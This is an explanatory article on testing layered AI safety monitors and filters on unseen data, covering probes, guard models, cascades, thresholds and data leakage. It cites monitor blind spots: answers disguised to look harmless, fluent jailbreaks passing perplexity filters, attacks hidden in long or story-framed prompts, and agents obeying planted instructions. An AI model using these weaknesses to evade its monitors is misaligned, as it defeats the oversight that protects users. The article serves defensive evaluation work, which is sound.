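# Evaluating stacked AI safety monitors and output filters on unseen data

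## What is a safety stack, and what does testing it on unseen data mean?

A safety stack is a set of automatic checks around a large language model that together determine whether an output reaches the user. Each check is a layer of the stack. Developers build stacks because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not always work. People keep finding phrasings, known as jailbreaks, that get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. When the potential misuse is serious, such as getting help with weapons or cyberattacks, a separate monitor can stop a response that the model would have given.

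A stack can fail by releasing something harmful or by blocking something harmless. To find out how often it does either, a developer runs it on examples with known correct labels and counts the mistakes. The count is only informative if the examples are new, because developers adjust the stack's many parts by looking at examples, and the finished stack will usually do better on those examples than on future traffic. Testing on unseen data means measuring the finished stack on examples that influenced none of the adjustments.

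### The layers and what they read

The simplest layer is a keyword filter, which flags any text containing a listed word or pattern. It needs almost no compute, but it misses wording that nobody listed. A likelihood filter flags text whose perplexity is above a set limit. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a given language model. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of such defences, that this filter works against attacks that add unreadable strings to a prompt. It does not detect attacks written in fluent prose.

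A probe works on the inside of the model. While a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier that someone has trained on those numbers. The plainest version multiplies the activations **x** of each token by learned weights **w**, averages over the *n* tokens, adds a constant *b*, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

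score = σ( (1/*n*) Σ **w**·**x**ⱼ + *b* )

Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) puts this at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for one open model, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model. The weakness of averaging is that a short harmful passage disappears in a long document. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) found that an averaging probe missed 99% of cyberattack requests hidden in very long prompts, while a probe that took the maximum over short windows of text missed 3%.

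A guard model is a separate language model that classifies text as harmful or harmless. Some developers fine-tune a model to do this. Others give a general-purpose model written instructions for judging the text, and a model used this way is usually called a language-model judge. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic chose fine-tuning because it let them fix particular weaknesses and use less computation. The judge that Kramár and colleagues used returns only a yes or no, without a score, so there is no threshold to set.

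Layers also differ in what text they cover. A layer that reads only the prompt can act before the model has written anything, but it cannot tell whether the model would have complied. A layer that reads only the response checks the text that could cause harm, but without the prompt it may miss what that text means. Sharma and colleagues used one classifier for prompts and another for responses. The response classifier computes a new score at every token, so it can stop a response partway through. Anthropic later replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the prompt and response together. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that attackers had got the model to disguise its answers so that they looked harmless to anyone who had not read the question.

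Results for one kind of text do not apply to another. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on a guard model, therefore treats detecting harmful prompts and detecting harmful responses as separate tasks, with five benchmarks for prompts and four for responses. Kramár and colleagues' probes process only prompts, so their error rates apply only to prompts.

### Three ways to combine layers

Take a stack of two layers, a probe and a guard model, each giving a score from 0 to 1, and send two exchanges through it. In the harmless one a student asks why two cleaning products must never be mixed and gets a safety explanation. The probe scores it 0.70, since the topic is alarming, and the guard model 0.10. In the harmful one the response contains veiled instructions for making a restricted chemical. The probe scores it 0.55 and the guard model 0.80. (The numbers are invented.)

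The first rule is to block an exchange if any layer flags it. With both thresholds at 0.60, the guard model catches the harmful exchange, but the probe flags the harmless one, so the student gets a refusal. Under this rule, adding a layer can never increase misses or reduce false alarms.

In a cascade, a layer that needs little compute screens everything and escalates suspicious items to a layer that needs more, which decides whether to block them. If the probe escalates anything scoring 0.50 or above, both exchanges go to the guard model, which releases the student's and blocks the other. A false alarm by the probe now leads to some extra computation instead of a refusal, so its threshold can be low. It also needs to be low, because at a threshold of 0.60 the harmful exchange would have gone out without the guard model running on it. A simple cascade blocks only what both layers flag, so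 at the same thresholds it misses at least as many harmful exchanges as either layer alone.

Running the second layer only on items the first layer escalates can save a lot of compute. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate total compute as the first layer's compute plus *f* times the second's, where *f* is the fraction of harmless items that the first layer escalates. Kramár and colleagues use a variant with two thresholds. Their stack releases items the probe scores below the lower threshold, blocks those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a judge. Sending about 8% of items to the judge gave fewer errors than using the probe or the judge alone, though the uncertainty ranges were wide and mostly overlapped.

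The third rule is a weighted sum, which combines the scores into one number before the stack decides. With weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the guard model, the harmless exchange gets 0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.43 and the harmful one gets 0.66. A threshold of 0.60 separates them. But a sum lets a low score offset a high one. If the probe had given the harmful exchange only 0.20, the total would have been 0.47 and the stack would have released it, despite the guard model's score of 0.80.

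Real stacks mix these rules. In the production system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe, a probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a guard model. The final score is a weighted sum that applies the weights used above to the raw scores, before they are converted to the 0–1 scale. How much any combination gains depends on whether its layers tend to miss the same items.

### Error rates and thresholds

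Whatever the rule, the stack ends in a score and a threshold, and it flags items that score at or above the threshold. Suppose a developer tests one on 200 harmful and 10,000 harmless exchanges, and counts the results at two thresholds:

| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, released | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 170 | 30 | 100 | 9,900 |
| 0.40 | 190 | 10 | 500 | 9,500 |

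The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful items that the stack releases, here 30 of 200, or 15%, at the higher threshold. Recall, also called the true-positive rate or detection rate, is the share of harmful items that it flags, here 85%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Overall accuracy is of little use when harm is rare, because a stack that released everything would still be right on 98% of these exchanges.

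Lowering the threshold to 0.40 cuts the miss rate to 5% but raises the false-positive rate to 5%. Changing the threshold can't improve both rates, because lowering it can only add flags, on harmful and harmless items alike. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), which tests guard models on instructions to robots, shows how large this tradeoff can be. With thresholds that flagged one or two of 71 harmless instructions, 50–90% of runs on the hardest class of harmful instruction leaked, meaning that the robot's model completed the task without the guard flagging it. With thresholds that flagged seven of the 71, the range fell to 13–62%. With only 71 harmless instructions, one or two unusual ones can change the threshold a lot.

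Researchers often report AUROC, which does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance.

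A monitor can have a high AUROC and still catch no harmful exchanges at a strict threshold. If every harmful exchange scores higher than 92% of the harmless ones and lower than the other 8%, the AUROC is 0.92. But any threshold strict enough to flag only 5% of harmless exchanges is above every harmful score, so recall is zero. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reports a similar result for a probe meant to predict whether an AI agent would obey a malicious instruction planted in its inputs. The AUROC was 0.922, but at the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the probe detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Gao considers the result insufficiently supported because he had set 40 such cases beforehand as the minimum for a sound test. Some of the gap also arises because the AUROC was computed over single runs and the threshold over groups of ten. But Tehabsim,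 Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested four detectors on twelve families of jailbreak and also found families with high AUROC and low recall at a strict threshold.

AUROC is still useful for comparing designs before anyone has chosen a threshold. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues measure the area under the curve only for false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale, because they found recall at a single point too noisy and the ordinary area unreliable in the range that mattered. A developer releasing a stack has one threshold and needs the two error rates at that threshold.

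### Four jobs for data

Every number above depends on choices that someone made by looking at examples. Four sets of examples follow from four jobs:

| Set | What developers do with it |
|---|---|
| Training set | Fit the weights of each layer; write and revise a judge's instructions |
| Fusion set | Fit the rule that combines the layers, such as the weights in a sum |
| Calibration set | Set the thresholds, including the one for escalation |
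| Test set | Measure the finished, frozen stack, and choose nothing |

Some of these choices do not look like fitting. Kramár and colleagues tried eight alternative instructions for their judge and kept the original, but they still used data to make that choice. Deciding which version to ship is also a choice informed by data. They trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on a "validation" set, which they also used to choose thresholds. That selection lowered error on the test set only slightly. The probe that happened to do best on the test set was often much better than the one they kept, but a team that picked it would have reported a result that was partly luck. A team therefore has to pick a version before it uses the test set.

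Setting a threshold requires a value judgement as well as data. Kramár and colleagues minimise a formula that weights the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate, and 25 times as heavily as the false-positive rate on legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. A simpler method is to set a limit on false alarms. Tehabsim and colleagues score a calibration set of harmless prompts and place the threshold so that, say, 5% of them score above it. The limit holds for prompts like those in the set. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated one detector on a tidy collection of written instructions and ran it on prompts from real users, it flagged 12% to 27% of the harmless ones, depending on the model it protected.

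An example is unseen if it had no influence on how the stack was built, whatever its file is labelled. In one experiment, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers by weighted sum and chose the weight that gave the lowest attack success rate on the test set. They therefore used the test set as a fusion set, which makes the result for the best weight somewhat optimistic. The effect is probably small, because they tuned only one number and equal weights did nearly as well for the best pair. It is still a case of leakage, which occurs when information about the test examples influences a choice made while building the stack.

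### A miss rate of what?

Even after a clean test, a result such as "5% missed" is easy to misread, partly because the unit is missing. A stack may score each token and make a decision on each message, while its operator cares about the rate per conversation or per attacker. Gao calculates the effect on false alarms. If a harmless task gives the monitor *n* independent chances to fire, each with probability *p*, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 5% and ten chances, 40.1% of harmless tasks would trigger at least one false alarm.

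The miss rate can rise or fall depending on whether misses are counted per message, per conversation, per attempt or per attacker. Suppose a harmful conversation has ten messages, the stack independently misses each with probability one half, and a single flag ends the conversation. Fewer than one such conversation in a thousand will get through unflagged. Now suppose an attacker makes ten independent attempts against a stack that misses only 5% of them. If the attacker needs just one success, they have a 40% chance of getting it. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures will succeed more often.

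Cunningham, Wei and colleagues count an attack as stopped if their classifier raises a flag at any point while the model is writing. They note that this may understate how often attacks succeed, because the model can output some harmful text before the flag.

The failure rate also depends on whether the denominator is all harmful requests or only the harmful responses the model produced. Wang and colleagues sent an open model 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet, and counted a response as harmful when another language model gave it the top score for harm. Without any guard, 7.8% of the prompts produced a harmful response. With a guard model called Llama Guard reading the responses, 6.1% did. A developer could report that only 6.1% of attacks got through, but nearly all the failed attacks failed because the model itself refused them. If the model answered the same way in both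 runs, the guard missed about 61 of 78 harmful responses, or 78%.

A detection rate calculated as a share of harmful requests counts flagged prompts that the model would have refused anyway. This is a legitimate measure if the report describes it that way. Tehabsim and colleagues, after finding by hand that the available labels did not reliably track usable harm, state that their figures count attack prompts detected, not harmful outputs prevented. The mix of requests also affects the result. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 9% of short, plain attack requests, 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks rewritten as stories. An average across these types would depend mostly on how many of each the testers had collected.

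Attack success rate, which red-teaming studies usually report, measures the model and its defences together, so it can be low even when one layer does nothing. Wang and colleagues found an average attack success rate of 23.9% across nine attack methods for the open model behind a perplexity filter, even though the filter let 95.8% of the attacks pass. With no filter, the rate was 23.7%.

The word "attack" in "attack success rate" is also misleading. According to Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the rate normally counts the goals that testers achieved, and the number of tries allowed per goal varies between studies. One study they examine used 392 tries. With that many, a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

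Attack success rates and miss rates also both rest on a grader, the person or model whose verdict serves as the true label. If a share *a* of responses is really harmful, the share that the grader marks as harmful will on average be

(grader's recall) × *a* + (grader's false-positive rate) × (1 − *a*).

Chouldechova and colleagues consider two systems that each produce harmful responses half the time, and a grader that is right on 80% of the responses from each. The measured rates of harmful responses can still be 60% for one system and 46% for the other. This happens if the grader marks 90% of the first system's harmful responses and 30% of its harmless ones as harmful, but marks only 76% of the second system's harmful responses and 16% of its harmless ones that way.

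## What goes wrong when two stages use the same examples?

If a developer uses the same examples for two stages of building a stack, or for both building and testing it, the reported miss rate can be lower than the real one. The stack itself can also perform worse than its layers would allow, because the developer combined them or set their thresholds using misleading scores. Testing on fresh examples corrects only the reported miss rate.

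### Why a layer does too well on its own training examples

Training adjusts a layer's weights until it separates the harmful training examples from the harmless ones. Some of the patterns the layer learns also hold for new text, but others are specific to those examples, such as an odd phrase that happens to occur in three of the harmful ones. These accidental patterns improve the layer's results only on its training set.

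In the extreme case, a layer has learned nothing general. Wolpert (1992) notes in *Stacked Generalization* that a look-up table can reproduce a training set perfectly, but such a table is useless for any example that isn't in it. A probe can come close to this. If each activation is a list of 4,000 numbers, a linear probe has 4,001 adjustable numbers, counting the constant. That is almost always enough to separate 4,001 examples perfectly, even if someone assigned the labels by tossing a coin. Developers restrain probes by penalising large weights or stopping the training early, which narrows the gap in performance between training examples and new ones but doesn't usually close it.

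The gap between error on training examples and error on new ones matters for fusion because it differs between layers. *Issues in Stacked Generalization* (Ting and Witten, 2011; first published in 1999) combined a decision tree, a naive Bayes classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier. On one artificial data set with 300 training examples, the nearest-neighbour classifier was wrong on 26.2% of new examples and naive Bayes on 17.1%. On the training examples, the order would have been reversed, because the nearest-neighbour classifier would have been right every time. It uses the labels of the three closest stored examples, weighting each by one over its distance, and the closest stored example to a training example is that example itself, at distance zero.

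Weighting the two classifiers by their results on the training set would have favoured nearest neighbour, the worse one. Ting and Witten fitted the weights to scores for held-out examples instead. For two of the three classes in the data, naive Bayes received weights of 0.72 and 0.65, while nearest neighbour received 0.07 and 0.23.

Raudys (2003), in *Experts' boasting in trainable fusion rules*, calls classifiers' outputs on their own training data "too self-assured". He argues that these outputs mislead whoever designs the fusion rule when samples are small.

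### A worked example with two layers

Take a stack of two layers that each return only a flag or no flag. Layer A catches 99% of the harmful examples in its training set but 80% of fresh ones. Layer B catches 85% of both. Each flags 1% of harmless items, and the layers make their errors independently. (All these numbers are invented.)

The developer combines the layers by adding log-likelihood ratios. To calculate the ratio for each possible output of a layer, the developer divides the share of harmful items that produce it by the share of harmless items that produce it, then takes the natural logarithm. A positive value is evidence of harm, and a negative value is evidence against it. A flag from B adds ln(0.85/0.01), or about +4.4, and no flag adds ln(0.15/0.99), or about −1.9. The stack blocks an item if the two layers' values sum to more than zero.

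A's numbers depend on which examples the developer uses to work them out. On A's training set, no flag from A counts ln(0.01/0.99), about −4.6. On fresh examples it counts ln(0.20/0.99), about −1.6. The sums are then:

| Layers that flag the item | Sum, fitted on A's training set | Sum, fitted on fresh examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 9.04 | 8.82 |
| A only | 2.71 | 2.49 |
| B only | −0.15 | 2.84 |
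| Neither | −6.48 | −3.49 |

The two columns lead to different decisions only when B alone flags an item. A fusion rule fitted on A's training set releases these items, so B has no effect. A rule fitted on fresh examples blocks them, so the stack blocks anything that either layer flags.

| Fusion rule fitted on | Misses measured on A's training set | Misses on fresh examples | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
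| A's training set | 1% | 20% | 1% |
| Fresh examples | 0.15% | 3% | 1.99% |

A developer who used A's training set for every step would report a miss rate of 1%, but the rate on new items would be 20%. Out of 1,000 new harmful items, the stack would release 200, and B would have flagged 170 of those. The better stack misses 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%. It blocks about twice as many harmless items, but at the chosen threshold of zero the method weights the miss rate and the false-positive rate equally, and their sum falls from 21 percentage points to about 5.

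The fusion method worked correctly, because dropping B was slightly better on the examples it was given. On A's training set, blocking on either flag would have cut misses by 0.85 percentage points, from 1% to 0.15%, but added 0.99 points of false positives.

Reusing examples can make the reported miss rate too low without harming the stack itself. Suppose A catches 98% of its training examples instead of 99%. The sum when only B flags becomes +0.54, so the stack blocks when either layer flags and misses 3% of fresh items, which is the best these two layers can do under this method. But a test on A's training set would put the miss rate at 0.02 × 0.15 = 0.3%, a tenth of the real figure. The stack starts to ignore B once A's recall on its training set passes about 98.8%.

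Scoring more of A's existing training examples wouldn't help. It would only measure the 99% more precisely, and the 99% is the wrong number.

### Thresholds set on training examples

A threshold can be set wrongly even though it is a single number, because its position depends on the whole distribution of scores, and training shifts that distribution.

Suppose a layer's scores for harmful items follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 3 for training examples and on 2 for fresh ones. A developer who uses the training examples to set a threshold that catches 95% of harmful items will put it at about 1.36. About 26% of fresh harmful items score below that, roughly five times the 5% the developer planned to miss. If the layer is the first in a cascade and escalates only items that score above 1.36, the second layer never receives those items, so the cascade will miss at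 least about 26% however good the second layer is.

Choosing a threshold to limit false alarms on training examples causes a different problem. Training pushes the scores of harmless examples down, so the threshold ends up too low for new ones. If harmless scores centre on 0 in the training set and on 0.5 in new traffic, again with a standard deviation of 1, a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless items will flag 3.4% of the new ones. If the developer raises the threshold after users complain about refusals, the miss rate measured before the change no longer applies.

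### Picking the best of many versions

Results can also look too good on examples that no layer has trained on. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a stack, each with a true miss rate of 10% on harmful items, and tests them all on the same 200 fresh harmful examples. An average version will miss 20 of them. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will, by luck, miss only about 12.5 on average. A team that ships that version and reports its score will then report a miss rate of about 6.2% instead of 10%.

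The bias grows with the number of versions and shrinks with the number of examples. With 100 versions, the best would miss about 5% of the 200 harmful examples on average. With 20 versions and 2,000 harmful examples, it would miss about 8.8%. Versions of a real stack usually share most of their parts and make many of the same errors, so the bias is smaller than in these cases. It is hard to say how much smaller without knowing how alike the versions are.

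Each of the 20 results is an unbiased measurement by itself, which makes this error easy to overlook. The bias comes from choosing the lowest result, and every version the team compared on those examples contributes to it, including the ones it dropped early. These versions might include a different instruction for the judge, another random starting point for the probe, or a layer that someone added and then removed.

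In the example, the versions were equally good, so choosing among them by luck made the reported result inaccurate but didn't select a worse version. When versions differ, a noisy comparison can also select a worse one. If one version misses 8% of harmful items and another misses 10%, the worse version will win about 24% of the time on 200 harmful examples, assuming independent errors and ties settled by a coin toss. Selection still helps on average, but the winner's miss rate needs to be measured again on other examples.

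### Where held-out scores for fusion came from

The standard way to avoid overconfident scores goes back to Wolpert's paper. He called the method stacked generalization. Machine-learning researchers now usually call it stacking, and they generally use the word for a combiner fitted to the outputs of other models. A safety stack may instead combine its layers by a fixed rule.

Wolpert's procedure works as follows:

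1. Set aside one example, train every model on the rest, and record each model's guess for the example set aside.
2. Repeat this for every example. The guesses, paired with the correct answers, form a new data set.
3. Fit the combiner on the new data set.
4. Train each model again on all the examples. For a new input, pass the models' guesses to the combiner.

The combiner therefore learns only from scores that each model gave to examples it had not trained on. These are called out-of-fold scores. Producing them by rotating through the data is called cross-fitting, and it remains the main alternative to a separate fusion set.

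Wolpert tested the method on turning written English into speech sounds. Each input was a window of seven letters, and the task was to give the sound of the middle one. He combined three deliberately weak models, which used only the third, fourth and fifth letters respectively. On 2,189 test windows, the models were right 23%, 69% and 25% of the time, and the combination was right 88% of the time. This large gain came from pooling three different pieces of information. Wolpert didn't run a version with reused training scores, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the held-out scores contributed. He called his experiments "toy" problems and wrote that many details of the method, including which combiner to use, were still a "black art".

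Ting and Witten studied which combiner to use. They reduced the computation by setting aside a tenth of the data at a time instead of one example, so they trained each model eleven times, ten times for the held-out scores and once for the final version. Their best combiner was a weighted sum of the probabilities that the three classifiers gave to each class. It had a lower error rate than the best single classifier on nine of ten data sets and the same rate on the tenth. On the largest, with 20,000 examples, the error rate fell from 25.0% to 20.7%. The improvement was statistically significant only on the four largest sets.

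Ting and Witten did not compare held-out scores with reused ones either. Stacking was less successful on two small data sets, of 214 and 351 examples, where they compared it with published results for two methods that each combine 50 decision trees. Stacking had error rates of 28.4% and 9.7%, while the better of the other two methods had 22.0% and 6.4%. They attributed this to cross-validation, which gives poor estimates when there is little data. The comparison is rough because the published results came from a somewhat different procedure.

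*Generating ensembles of heterogeneous classifiers using Stacked Generalization*, a review by Sesmero, Ledezma and Sanchis (2015), reports that stacking had become a common way to combine classifiers of different types. Other researchers asked whether training a combiner was worthwhile at all. Duin (2002), in *The Combining Classifier*, wrote that fixed combining rules are almost always suboptimal, but that whether a trained combiner does better depends on the circumstances, including how the data for the two stages overlap.

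### A fusion rule can overfit held-out scores too

Using held-out scores removes the layers' overconfidence. The fusion rule can still fit chance patterns in those scores, and a more flexible rule will fit more of them.

Wolpert illustrates this with a single model that is right 70% of the time, whatever it guesses. When it is wrong, the right answer is always one particular alternative. The best policy is to accept every guess, but a combiner that has only a few past examples of each guess and follows the majority may not learn this. With three examples of a guess, there is a 21.6% chance that the model was wrong on at least two, which would teach the combiner to overrule a guess that is usually right. With 21 examples, the chance that the model was wrong on most of them falls to 2.6%. Wolpert therefore recommends combiners that are "relatively global" and smooth, meaning that they draw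 on many examples for each decision and don't try to reproduce every one.

A safety stack can run into this problem if its fusion rule is a table with one entry for each combination of flags. Five layers that each return yes or no produce 32 combinations, and ten produce 1,024. Harmful examples are scarce, so many entries would be based on few examples or none. Raudys studied this kind of table. A related paper, *Reducing the overconfidence of base classifiers when combining their decisions*, derives formulas for correcting the scores that go into the table, as an alternative to holding out examples. The formulas apply to a family of classifiers that model each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points. Fine-tuned guard models don't have that form, so developers can't apply the formulas to them directly.

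Ting and Witten's results show how much the choice of combiner can matter. On a data set with ten classes and 200 training examples, the best single classifier had an error rate of 32.8%. Combining the held-out probabilities with a weighted sum lowered it to 31.3%, but combining them with a decision tree raised it to 41.7%. Ting and Witten attribute this to the tree modeling interactions between its inputs, which is the wrong approach for pooling several classifiers' confidence. Having so few examples probably made the problem worse. With 20,000 examples, the tree had a lower error rate than the best single classifier (22.3% versus 25.0%), but it had a higher one on two data sets of about 4,000 and 5,000 examples.

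### When simple rules and reused examples do little harm

A fixed rule cannot overfit because it is not fitted to any examples. If the developer in the two-layer example had decided in advance to block whatever either layer flags, the stack would have missed 3% of fresh items, whichever examples the developer had. The reported miss rate could still have been wrong, because a test on A's training set would have given 0.15%.

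Fixed rules, however, take no account of how good each layer is. Ting and Witten compared their weighted sum with a simple majority vote. The vote did about as well on several data sets and slightly better on two, with error rates of 15.0% against 15.2% and 16.1% against 16.2%. But where one classifier was far better than the other two, they could outvote it. On a data set of spoken vowels, the error rate was 2.6% for the best classifier, 13.0% for the vote, and 2.5% for the weighted sum. The same could happen in a safety stack that averages a strong guard model with several poor filters.

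Fitting one or two numbers on the evaluation data is a reasonable compromise. Suppose a developer tries eleven weights for summing two layers' scores on 2,000 fresh harmful examples, and the real miss rate is 5% for every weight. If the eleven versions erred independently, the lowest measured miss rate would be about 0.8 percentage points too low. Neighbouring weights lead to nearly the same decisions, so the real bias would be smaller. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tuned such a weight on their test set. Setting a threshold on fresh examples is similarly safe. If the threshold is set to flag 10 of 1,000 harmless calibration items, the expected false-positive rate on new items of the same kind is between 1.0% and 1.1%, though the rate for any one calibration set can easily differ from that by a few tenths of a percentage point.

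These reassurances assume that each layer's scores come from examples it wasn't trained on. The stack in the worked example had only two fitted numbers per layer, but it still had a 20% miss rate because one of those numbers came from A's own training examples. Having few parameters limits how closely a fusion rule can fit chance patterns, but it can't correct a layer whose scores are systematically too good.

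Reusing a layer's training examples for fusion is nearly harmless when the layer does about as well on them as on new ones. The clearest case is a layer that was never adapted to those examples, such as a guard model trained elsewhere on other data, or a language-model judge whose instructions nobody revised after looking at its mistakes on them. Another is a layer with few adjustable parameters and a large training set. If A had caught 82% of its training examples and 80% of fresh ones, the developer would have chosen the right fusion rule and reported a miss rate of 2.7% instead of 3%. A developer can check this by comparing each layer's recall on its training set with its recall on examples it has not used. If the two figures are similar for every layer, reusing the examples will add little overconfidence to the fusion stage.

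When data is very scarce, fitting both stages on the same examples can produce a better stack. Held-out scores usually produce a better fusion rule than reused ones, but they come from copies of the layers trained on fewer examples, which adds noise. With only 40 harmful examples, setting aside 20 for fusion would leave 20 for training the layers, which would weaken both stages. Fitting everything on all 40 may then work better, if the developer keeps the fusion rule simple and estimates the miss rate from other data.

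## How should the data be divided among the stages?

The standard procedure uses four separate sets of examples, one for each stage of building and testing the stack. The developer divides the examples before starting work, then goes through the stages in a fixed order. The order matters because a fusion rule combines the scores of particular layers and a threshold applies to the scores of a particular fusion rule, so retraining one probe can make both the rule and the threshold wrong.

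### The procedure in order

1. Train the layers on the training set. The developer can read these examples, compare designs, rewrite a judge's instructions and decide when to stop training. It helps to hold back part of the training set for these comparisons.
2. Freeze the layers. This covers their weights, the judge's instructions, the version of any outside model and the way the software shortens long texts.
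3. Run the frozen layers on the fusion set, and fit the fusion rule to their scores and the correct labels. Nobody changes a layer because of what this step shows.
4. Freeze the fusion rule. Run it on the calibration set, and use the resulting scores and labels to set the thresholds and nothing else.
5. Freeze the thresholds. Write down how to count a miss and who or what the grader will be.
6. Run the whole stack on the test set once, and report the result.

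A developer can go back and change an earlier stage, but must then replace the examples that prompted the change. If someone reads the misses on the fusion set and retrains a probe to fix them, those examples have become training examples, and the fusion stage needs new ones. Reading the misses on the test set is likewise a good way to find out what to improve, but the improved stack must then be tested on new examples. Rerunning a test after a crash does no harm if nobody has seen any results.

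Some stacks need fewer sets. A fixed rule, such as blocking whatever any layer flags, needs no fusion set. A guard model from another company needs no training set, although the developer still has to find out what that company trained it on.

The data used to set a threshold should be kept separate from the test data, even though a threshold is only one number. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) gives an extreme example, a "pessimistic" threshold for a guard model, set at the lowest score of any known harmful example. The model then misses none of those examples, however good or bad it is, so they can't be used to measure its miss rate. If the threshold came from 120 harmful examples, the expected miss rate on new ones of the same kind would be 1 in 121, or 0.8%, and the threshold might be so low that the model flagged much of the harmless traffic.

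Developers can also choose the threshold that gives their guardrail the best test result. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that trying a range of thresholds on a benchmark of 50 items raised the F1 score of an ensemble of small neural networks from 0.77 to 0.92. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are really harmful. Part of the gain is probably real, because the default threshold suited the ensemble's scores badly. But 50 items are too few to show how much of the gain is luck, and *GuardNet* warns that tuning a threshold on the final test set makes the results too optimistic.

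### Setting thresholds in a cascade

In a cascade, the guard model receives only the items that the probe escalates, and these aren't a random sample. Suppose a calibration set contains 10,000 harmless items, 9,000 on ordinary topics and 1,000 on alarming ones such as poisons. The probe escalates 100 of the ordinary items and 400 of the alarming ones. The guard model, at its current threshold, flags 1% of ordinary items and 10% of alarming ones, whether or not the probe escalates them. (These numbers are invented.)

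| Items the guard model runs on | Ordinary | Alarming | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmless items | 9,000 | 1,000 | 190 | 1.9% |
| Escalated items | 100 | 400 | 41 | 8.2% |
| Escalated items, after lowering the probe's threshold | 600 | 600 | 66 | 5.5% |

Suppose a developer is willing to block 1.9% of harmless traffic and sets the guard model's threshold on all 10,000 items. The cascade will then block only 41 of them, or 0.41%. The threshold is therefore higher than it needs to be, and the guard model releases harmful items that it could have caught within the limit on false alarms.

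In the last row, the developer has lowered the probe's threshold to catch more harm. The guard model's threshold is unchanged, but its false-positive rate on escalated items has fallen from 8.2% to 5.5% because more of those items are ordinary. The false-positive rate of the whole cascade has risen from 0.41% to 0.66%, so a guard-model threshold set on the earlier 500 escalated items is out of date.

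The developer sets the probe's threshold, freezes it, and then sets the guard model's threshold on the calibration items that the probe escalates. The target miss rate should still apply to all items, including those the probe releases. If the probe fails to escalate 4% of harmful items and the target for the cascade is 10%, the guard model can miss at most 6 of every 96 harmful items it receives, or 6.25%. If it missed 10% of them, the cascade's miss rate would be 13.6%.

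The same problem comes up outside safety. Aperstein and Apartsin (2025), in *CalexNet*, study image classifiers in which easy pictures leave the network early and hard ones continue to later stages. They point out that setting a later stage's threshold on the whole validation set makes its precision look too high, because the set includes easy pictures that would already have left. They therefore use only the validation pictures that reach that stage. The largest gain in their experiments came from a different change, to the training targets, so the paper is better evidence for the reasoning than for the size of the benefit.

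Calibrating on escalated items also leaves less data for the later stages. On one of Aperstein and Apartsin's data sets, the first stage left between 200 and 300 of about 500 validation pictures per class. The loss is smaller when the early stages decide fewer items. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, built a cascade of three language-model judges that compare pairs of texts. Starting with 500 calibration items, they calibrated each judge on the items the earlier ones had declined to decide. In one experiment on summaries, the two cheaper judges decided about 31% of the test items, so roughly 340 calibration items would have been left for the most expensive judge.

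Reports of cascades can also be confusing because an escalation rate may refer to all items or only to those that reached a given layer. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) states that the rate for its second judge applies only to items that the first judge escalated. If the first judge escalates 25% of all items and the second escalates 20% of those, the third judge receives 5% of all items.

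Setting the thresholds one after the other is simple but may not find the best pair. In *CascadeFilter*, He, Zhong and colleagues (2026) set two thresholds together in a system that selects documents matching a description. A small model first reads extracts, then the full document if it is unsure, and an expensive model handles whatever remains. They store the small model's results for every document that any candidate threshold could send onward, so they can calculate the cost and routing of every pair without running the small model again. Only the calibration sample needs labels from the expensive model, and they fix the list of candidate pairs before looking at those labels.

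He and colleagues show why tuning the first threshold by itself can fail in such a system. With that threshold fixed, sending more documents from the second stage to the expensive model can only reduce disagreement with that model. But sending more from the first stage to the second can increase disagreement, because the small model sometimes gets a document right from an extract and wrong from the full text. A safety cascade has the same problem if its probe can block items as well as release them. If the probe can only release or escalate, lowering its threshold never adds misses.

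Trying 20 values for each of the two thresholds gives 400 pairs, so the best-scoring pair will tend to do better on the calibration set than on unseen data. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) describes a way to set both thresholds on one calibration set, with a statistical margin added because the same data determined the first.

### Cross-fitting when harmful examples are scarce

Four sets are easy to fill with harmless text, but harmful examples are often too few. Cross-fitting, which goes back to Wolpert's held-out guesses, lets the same examples serve for both training and fusion. For a safety stack, the procedure is:

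1. Set aside the calibration and test sets. Divide the remaining examples at random into *K* folds of equal size, with the same share of harmful examples in each.
2. Score each fold with copies of the layers trained on the other *K* − 1 folds. Pool these out-of-fold scores in a table of *n* rows, one for each example, with a column for each layer.
3. Fit the fusion rule to the table and the correct labels.
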